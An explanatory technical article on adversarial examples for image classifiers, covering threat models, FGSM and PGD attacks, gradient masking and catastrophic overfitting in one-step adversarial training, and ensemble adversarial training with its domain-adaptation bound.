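# Adversarial logit pairing and ensemble adversarial training as defences against adversarial examples

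## Adversarial examples, attacks and what a robustness score means

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and a change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, give a wrong answer with high confidence. One defence, ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), trains a classifier partly on adversarial examples made with other models. Another, adversarial logit pairing, which Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed in 2018, penalises a classifier for scoring an image and its attacked copy differently. Both seemed to be the best defences of their day for large photographs, but stronger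 attacks later removed much or nearly all of the robustness that the first tests had shown. To understand how published scores could be so far off, readers need to know how attacks work and what a failed attack proves.

Most of the experiments use three labelled image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The most common version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its organisers never released the test labels, so researchers report results on its 50,000 validation images. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) regard this practice as a weakness.

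### Saying what the attacker may do

Testing a defence first requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could prove the defender wrong.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

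The attacker is usually limited by one number, the perturbation budget or epsilon (ε), which is the most that any single pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 16. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 16/255, or about 0.063. The usual budget on MNIST is far larger, 0.3 on the rescaled range, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible. Budgets need to stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square and no classifier can do better than guess.

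In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, and in a black-box attack, the attacker does not. A common black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. The American standards institute NIST (2025) has a separate gray-box class for attackers with partial knowledge, such as those who know only the architecture, whereas Tramèr and colleagues count such attackers as black-box.

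Together, these items make a claim that others can check. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers the example of 90% accuracy under a budget of 0.031 (8 on the 0–255 scale) against an attacker with full white-box access.

Such attackers may not exist. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that an intruder who can both read a model's weights and alter its image stream might as well change the prediction directly, and that shifting a picture by one pixel is invisible to people yet may exceed the budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is narrow, but argue that a model which fails under a small pixel budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This is a good argument for using the budget to expose weak defences, but it gives less reason to trust a high score, which covers only pixel changes up to ε.

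### Scores, losses and why small changes add up

An image classifier ends its computation with one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and frog become probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. In this example it is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 2.32 if it shows a frog. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that, with ten classes, a loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.30, guarantees a mistake. The nine wrong classes share more than 90% of the probability, so at least one of them must have a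 higher probability than the true class.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss on a fixed set of images, while an attack adjusts an image to raise the loss without changing the parameters. Both use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter or pixel value increases.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs to explain why a tiny change to an image can matter. Suppose that an attacker moves every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 8/255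 to each input, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the log-odds between two classes, this raises a probability of 40% to 64%.

The effect depends on the direction of each change. If the attacker had chosen each input's direction by coin toss, the contributions would mostly have cancelled, and the typical movement would have been around 0.017. The sum also grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget per pixel stays the same.

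Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on actual networks and found that an image and its adversarial copy lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The weighted sum explains how small changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

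### One step and many steps

The linear picture led Goodfellow and colleagues to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss L for the true class y, and works backwards to the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value. Only the sign of each entry is kept, plus or minus. Each pixel value then moves by the full budget in that direction, and the attacker clips anything that has left the valid range:

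x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image and θ is the model's parameters. FGSM needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. For a linear two-class model, it finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on telling 3s from 7s. On a deeper MNIST network, it produced an error rate of 89.4% at a budget of 0.25. But in a deep network, the gradient at the starting image describes the loss only near that image, so a full-budget step may not produce an effective attack. Carlini and colleagues stress that FGSM was a demonstration and that nobody should use it alone to evaluate a defence.

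Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from the original image or, better, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the sign.
4. Pull back any value that now differs from the original by more than ε, and any that has left the valid range. This is the projection: if a pixel began at 100 and the budget is 8, a step to 109 ends at 108.
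5. Repeat from the second item for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Without the random start, the procedure is the iterated FGSM used in slightly earlier papers. For a targeted attack of either kind, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and moves the input against the gradient to reduce that loss.

Anyone testing a defence with PGD must choose the number of steps and the step size together, because their product limits how far the attack can move the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, enough to get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region with three steps to spare. Twenty steps of size 0.1 would not have reached the edge. To check that an attack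 has used enough steps, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number and confirming that the attack does no better. At a budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, though they cite one case that took a million.

Random restarts matter because the loss, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks. An attack may climb a different peak from each starting point, and it needs to succeed only once. Mądry and colleagues measured both effects on an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly.

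| Attack (budget 0.3) | Steps | Starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered the accuracy of their network modestly, from 50.0% to 45.8%. Attack settings can matter much more for other models. Mosbach and colleagues attacked an MNIST network whose training included a penalty on large logits. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the default PGD settings (40 steps, one start). Using 200 larger steps lowered that to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%.

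The last setting is the loss that the attack maximises. Cross-entropy is the default, but if a model is so confident that its probability for the true class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this by computing the loss directly from the logits, for example from the difference between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes. More generally, changing the loss can defeat some forms of gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

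### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary images and FGSM images equal weight in training, their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of FGSM examples.

Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, a min-max problem:

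min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes δ that the budget permits, and E is the average over images x and labels y. The inner problem, which is the attacker's task, is to find the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss small under those changes. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and the training algorithm updates the parameters on the images PGD returns instead of the originals.

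If the inner maximum were exact and the loss close to zero on every image, no attack within the budget could succeed on those images. PGD does not guarantee an exact maximum, but Mądry and colleagues argued that it comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to every defence. On a network trained with a different logit penalty, Mosbach and colleagues found images for which PGD succeeded only from a lucky starting point.

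Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary training update needs one forward and one backward pass, and every attack step adds another pair. FGSM therefore roughly doubles the computation, seven-step PGD multiplies it by about eight, and 40-step PGD by about 41. On ImageNet, one run through the training images with ten-step PGD takes about 14 million pairs of passes, compared with 1.28 million without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues had this in mind when they looked for a way to produce strong adversarial examples with less computation.

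### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers would like to know the share it classifies correctly under every permitted change, but there are too many possible changes to check. With a budget of 8, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of combinations has about 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

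A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can inspect, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists within the budget, because the attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured with a given attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Suppose one attack fools a model on 700 of 1,000 test images, giving a measured robust accuracy of 30%, and another fools it on 600, giving 40%. The two sets of images only partly overlap, and together the attacks fool the model on 850. An image counts as robust only if the model withstands both attacks on it, so the upper bound on robust accuracy falls to 15%. Carlini and colleagues ask for robustness to be counted this way, image by image across all attacks, which is stricter than reporting the result of the best single attack. A third attack could lower the bound further but could not raise it.

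*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) notes that stronger attacks give tighter bounds on a model's robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack's result as a stand-in for the true worst case. It warns that if the weak attack used for evaluation also guides the design of the defence, training may improve only the stand-in, raising the measured score without removing the adversarial examples.

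A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a particular image. The share of images that are classified correctly and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a verifier could certify 50 of the 1,000 images above, the true value would lie between 5% and 15%. Lower bounds tend to be very low unless the designers built the network with the proof in mind. Mosbach and colleagues wrote in 2018 that certification methods did not yet scale to ImageNet. A few months later, Carlini and colleagues knew of some that did, but only for budgets far smaller than those the best uncertified defences appeared to withstand. A certificate also covers only the images someone has checked. In 2025, NIST still described many protections for machine-learning systems as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work and that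 new attacks may defeat them.

### Targeted and untargeted claims

The attacker's goal changes the meaning of a score as much as the budget does. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes, whereas a targeted attack must produce one randomly chosen class. Success in a targeted attack is therefore more impressive, but robustness to targeted attacks alone is a weaker claim for a defence. As Engstrom and colleagues explain, a model that resists attempts to make it classify a photograph of a dog as a toaster may still be fooled by an attacker who accepts any wrong answer.

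A good reason to use targeted tests on ImageNet is that many of its classes are similar, such as related breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can easily succeed by making a classifier confuse two of them. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommended targeted attacks for evaluating attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this advice does not apply to showing that a defence is secure.

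In practice, a targeted attack sometimes does better than an untargeted one, because real attacks search imperfectly. An untargeted attack usually lowers the true class's score, while a targeted attack raises another class's score, which is sometimes easier. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 92.7% under a 40-step targeted attack and 93.2% under a 40-step untargeted attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to run both and to state which kind produced the number they report.

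## Gradient masking in models trained against one-step attacks

A classifier may withstand a gradient-based attack because it is robust, with no adversarial examples within the attack's budget, or because its gradients do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist. The second case is called gradient masking, a term Tramèr and colleagues credit to a 2016 paper by Nicolas Papernot and others. A masked model still misclassifies adversarial examples that an attacker finds another way, such as by making them on a different model.

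Masking tends to produce test results that a properly working attack would not. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can do everything that an attacker without them can, so white-box attacks should fool the model at least as often as transferred examples. A step along the gradient should do more damage than a step in a random direction. Accuracy under attack should not exceed accuracy on unaltered images or rise as the budget grows. A result that breaks one of these rules suggests that the attack is following a misleading gradient, but obeying them all does not prove that a model is robust. *Obfuscated Gradients* later classified cases of masking by their cause. In the models below, training causes the masking unintentionally.

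### A large model trained on one-step attacks

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on fairly small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied it to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked copies, and each copy counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as an unaltered image. They drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16 for every copy, because networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget.

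Their attack takes one step towards y_LL, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

Tramèr and colleagues call this attack Step-LL. Kurakin and colleagues preferred it to FGSM because a network trained and tested with FGSM classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones (87.0% at a budget of 16, compared with 76.6%). They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds to an image carries information about the label, and the network can learn to recognise that pattern. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which does not use the true label, and with multi-step attacks, whose patterns are harder to predict.

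*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. Its alternative explanation is that, on a network trained with one-step examples, a small step along the gradient sign can lower the loss instead of raising it. If so, label leaking is partly a case of gradient masking.

The adversarially trained Inception v3 and an ordinary one both classified about 78% of unaltered images correctly. Their accuracy under attack at a budget of 16 was as follows.

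| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps away from the true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues reported the model's failure against multi-step attacks but still expected it to have some protection from black-box attacks, because multi-step examples transfer badly. Between ordinary ImageNet networks, 47% to 59% of successful FGSM examples also fooled a second network, compared with 9% to 15% for the 20-step attack towards the least likely class. Black-box attacks therefore seemed unlikely to succeed, since multi-step examples rarely transferred and the model appeared to resist one-step examples. However, the evidence for that resistance came from one-step examples made on the model itself.

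### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. One-step training replaces the worst permitted change in the min-max problem with the output of a one-step attack:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ], where x_FGSM is the image after the FGSM step

A sufficiently flexible network can make this quantity small in two ways. At a robust minimum, no permitted change produces a high loss:

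L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

At what Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, harmful changes still exist, but the one-step attack does not find them:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss can be equally low at both.

Training can reach the degenerate minimum because the parameters θ determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and, through the gradient, what that image looks like. If training makes the loss bend sharply very close to each photograph, the gradient there describes only the bend and not how the loss changes farther away, so a full-budget step in that direction may not fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not want. They therefore train partly on examples made with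 other models, because the network being trained cannot influence those examples.

This argument shows that a degenerate minimum exists, but not that training reaches it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore examined Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 model. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after Step-LL with the loss after a many-step attack, which they used as an estimate of the unknown maximum. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (They write that Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but they treat the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figure must be the share of the optimum that Step-LL reaches.) The many-step attack may have missed the true maximum, in which case the real shares are lower. For a second network, Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8% with adversarial training.

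The one-step and many-step attacks also pointed in less similar directions, with their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size was larger in the adversarially trained model (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), which rules out the explanation that the loss had become flat around the images.

Adversarial training made the Step-LL attack produce weaker examples. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the Step-LL examples made on the adversarially trained model, compared with 39.2% of those made on an ordinary Inception v3. If the trained model had only learned to resist Step-LL examples, those made on it should have fooled other networks as often as before.

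Tramèr and colleagues also took 500 correctly classified images and searched around each for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that partly followed the gradient and fooled the model. At budgets of 10 and 16, they found none for about 80% of the images and 90 or more for most of the rest. A gradient-based test would have counted that 80% as safe.

### Transferred examples and a random first step

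Because the gradient at the image was a poor guide, Tramèr and colleagues tried gradients computed elsewhere. The table gives error rates, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Attack (budget 16) | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
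| Random step, then Step-LL, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two smaller Step-LL steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the ordinary network, white-box examples do far more damage than transferred ones, as expected. On the adversarially trained network, transferred examples do more damage, raising the error rate about 14 percentage points above its level on unaltered images, while the white-box step raises it by fewer than five. The training still gives some protection, since the same transferred examples produce an error rate of 43.8% on the ordinary network, but much less than the white-box test suggests.

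A white-box attacker can do better still by moving a short way from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack R+FGSM:

x₁ = x + α · sign(n), with n drawn from the normal distribution N(0, I)

x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ L(θ, x₁, y))

Like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient computation. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues set α to half the budget and aimed the gradient step at the least likely class. Each pixel value first moves up or down by 8 at random, then by another 8 according to the gradient at the new point. The two moves either add up to 16 or cancel, so roughly half of the pixel values end where they started. The adversarially trained model's error rate still rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

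The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, so a stronger attack is only weak evidence of masking. A better test is whether a random first step works better than a gradient first step. Two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step against the ordinary Inception v3, but worse against the adversarially trained one, which means that the gradient at the image was less useful there than a random direction. This test did not show masking in the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, whose error rate was 37.5% with a random first step and 41.6% with two gradient steps, although transferred examples still produced a higher error rate on it than the white-box single step did (31.0% compared with 21.4%).

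The random step makes black-box attacks less effective. R+Step-LL examples made on Inception v4 caused a 31.4% error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a network on R+FGSM examples from MNIST for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, later repeated this kind of training with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so the result of a single run depended heavily on the random seed.

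One MNIST network, which used input dropout, largely avoided the problem. Input dropout randomly removes some input values during training. After FGSM training, the network's error rate was 11.6% under FGSM, 11.1% under R+FGSM and at most 8.9% under transferred examples. Tramèr and colleagues think that dropout makes the training attacks more varied. But it helped three other architectures very little, and they left it out of their ImageNet models because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

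### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues studied fully trained networks, whereas Wong and colleagues tracked robustness during training and found that it can vanish suddenly. Early in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, a network becomes reasonably robust. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images, while it still resists FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it explained why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

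In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse at a budget of 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM was solving the inner problem almost exactly. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, training was approaching a robust minimum and then switched to a degenerate one.

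To follow the change in the shape of the loss, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment. This is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the permitted region, in which case FGSM finds the worst change exactly. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

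The same thing happened in a tiny network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify responsible filters in deep networks, so this result shows one way masking can arise but is not a general explanation.

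### Shorter steps, straighter gradients

Wong and colleagues proposed a small change to the attack used in training. The modified attack starts from a point drawn uniformly from the whole permitted region, takes one gradient step, and clips the result to the budget. They tested the trained CIFAR-10 networks against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at a budget of 8.

| Training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
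|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8 | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 8 | 38.86% |
| One step from a random start | 8 | 44.01% |
| One step from a random start | 10 | 46.06% |
| One step from a random start | 16 | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | not given | 50.69% |

The one-step runs with a random start took about 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD took 69. To stop training before the network lost its robustness, Wong and colleagues checked its accuracy on one batch of training images with a five-step PGD attack. Stopping early preserved part of the robustness, but the network also had less training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14%, compared with 85.32% for the random start with a step size of 8.

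They attributed the benefit of the random start to more varied pixel changes. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, and R+FGSM changes each by the full budget or not at all, so a network trained on either is never trained on the changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every pixel change set to the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the intermediate values were not necessary.

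Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the total change smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. If that is right, a shorter step should work just as well without randomness. With early stopping, plain FGSM training reached a robust accuracy of 45.35% with a step size of 7 and 36.35% with the usual step size of 8, while training with the random start reached 45.60%. This is good evidence against the variety explanation, and it also suggests why the random start stops working at larger budgets. It raised the largest budget at which training succeeded from 6 to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was again 0%.

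Andriushchenko and Flammarion then added a penalty, GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32. However, the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone and cancels much of the time saved by one-step training.

Their ImageNet results differ from the CIFAR-10 pattern. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2 or 4. At a budget of 6, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. They could not repeat these runs with several seeds, so it remains unclear how far conclusions from small images apply to large photographs.

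### Explanations and remedies since 2025

Researchers keep proposing remedies, which *SORA* (2026) sorts into random noise, extra penalties, adaptive step sizes and better starting points for the attack. They disagree more about the cause than about the remedies.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few abnormal training examples appear before the collapse, and that a penalty discouraging them prevented the collapse in its experiments. The attack lowers the loss on these examples instead of raising it, an effect that *Cascade* had connected with label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that after the collapse the network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share, but it does not establish that the forgetting causes the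 collapse.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that the one-step attack adds a pattern characteristic of each class, and that the network develops a separate internal pathway that responds to it. Kurakin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for label leaking. After a collapse at a budget of 16, one of Zhao and colleagues' networks classified 76.62% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the ten-step PGD examples. Further training on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the collapse soon returned. They therefore recommend a penalty on weights far from their layer's average.

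In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) traced the collapse by retraining a network with plain FGSM and saving its weights, along with a running average of them, every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. On a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, so the training loss does almost nothing to pull the weights back. This agrees with the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that the training algorithm can fail to distinguish robust solutions from degenerate ones, and adds that no barrier in the training loss separates them.

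The nearly constant loss is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, since a network that suddenly classifies most of its training attacks correctly should have a lower loss. Pan's strong label smoothing may explain part of the difference. It gives the wrong classes some probability in the training targets, which keeps the loss well above zero even for correct answers. The backdoor account, in which the network benefits from recognising the attack, remains in tension with the drift account, in which it gains almost nothing.

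Pan's remedy checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. The underlying training method uses one-step attacks and two penalties. One penalty is the squared difference between the logits of an image and its attacked copy, much as in adversarial logit pairing. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Many-step PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% and took about twice as long.

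Pan calculates that the four runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Monitoring can also miss a collapse. After the plain FGSM run collapsed, robust accuracy was still 86% under a three-step PGD attack, although a ten-step attack broke the network. In one run of the method with penalties, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images collapsed.

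## Ensemble adversarial training: method, guarantee and results

In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues made most of the adversarial examples on other networks with fixed parameters, rather than making all of them on the network being trained. These other networks are the ensemble. They are used only during training, so the final classifier is a single network.

The procedure is as follows:

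1. Take one or more classifiers that have already finished training and freeze their parameters.
2. For each batch of images, draw a source model at random from the frozen classifiers and the network in training.
3. Attack half of the images with Step-LL, the single step towards the least likely class, using the source model's gradient. Replace the originals with the attacked copies and keep the correct labels.
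4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.
5. Draw a new source for the next batch.

If φ stands for the parameters of a frozen source, each attacked image is

x_φ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(φ, x, y_LL))

and training tries to lower L(θ, x_φ, y). In ordinary one-step training, φ and θ are the same, which is what makes the degenerate minimum possible. With a frozen source, no change to θ alters x_φ, so the loss falls only if the network classifies the attacked image better. Tramèr and colleagues call this decoupling.

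The method also relies on transfer. Many adversarial examples fool several models, so an example made on another network should come reasonably close to the worst permitted change. At the start of training, this approximation is rougher than the one from the network's own gradient, because transferred examples do less damage to an ordinary network than white-box ones. The source networks are frozen, so each supplies the same gradient for a given photograph in every pass through the data, however much the network being trained has improved.

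Tramèr and colleagues considered two other ways to avoid the degenerate minimum. Training on many-step attacks works but takes far more computation. Training a second network to generate the attacks would need careful tuning, because either the generator or the classifier might overpower the other, and training would end in a similar degenerate state.

Ensemble adversarial training can take less computation than ordinary one-step adversarial training, because the frozen models' gradients do not change and can be computed once for the whole training set. With three frozen models and the network itself as sources, only about one batch in four would then need an extra forward and backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory and cut the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16 to make room. Training converged more slowly, partly because the examples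 from the frozen models were harder. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the training images, compared with 187 for ordinary one-step adversarial training.

### A guarantee against similar attackers

A low loss on borrowed examples shows that a network resists the attackers used in training. To extend this to other attackers, Tramèr and colleagues used a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one or more kinds of data and then applied to another. Informally, their theorem states that a network robust to the attackers used in training also has bounded error against a future black-box attacker, provided that attacker is not much stronger on average.

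The formal version covers a simplified case, in which the network trains only on examples from the frozen models. Let A₁, …, A_k be the distributions of attacked images that the k training attackers produce, and let B be the distribution that the future attacker produces. The network trains on N images, N/k from each training attacker. H is the set of all classifiers that training could return. For a classifier h in H, R̂(h) is its average loss on the training images and R(h, B) is its expected loss on the future attacker's images. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, every h in H satisfies

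| R̂(h) − R(h, B) | ≤ disc(A, B) + 2·R_N(H) + O( √( ln(1/ρ) / N ) )

R_N(H) is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the classifiers in H can fit random labels on N examples. Both it and the last term shrink towards zero as N grows. The discrepancy term does not:

disc(A, B) = (1/k) Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Aᵢ[ h₁(x) = h₂(x) ] − P_B[ h₁(x) = h₂(x) ] |

The discrepancy is based on how often two classifiers in H agree on images from a training attacker and how often they agree on images from the future attacker. Each training attacker's contribution is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of classifiers in H, and the discrepancy is the average contribution. If two classifiers agree on 90% of the images from a training attacker but on only 60% of the future attacker's, the training attacker's contribution is at least 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explain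 that the discrepancy is small if models rank in roughly the same order of robustness against the training attacks and the future attack.

Suppose the loss is the error rate, N is large enough to ignore the last two terms, and the network misclassifies 5% of its attacked training images. The future attacker can then raise the error rate to at most 15% if the discrepancy is 0.1. With a discrepancy of 0.6, the limit is 65%, and more training data would not lower it.

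For a flexible network, the discrepancy may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. If two classifiers agree on all of the training attacker's one-step examples and on none of the future attacker's many-step examples, the discrepancy reaches its maximum of 1 and the theorem permits an error rate of 100%. Such a pair can exist as long as the network can tell the two kinds of image apart. Large networks probably can, since one-step patterns were easy to learn in the label-leaking experiments.

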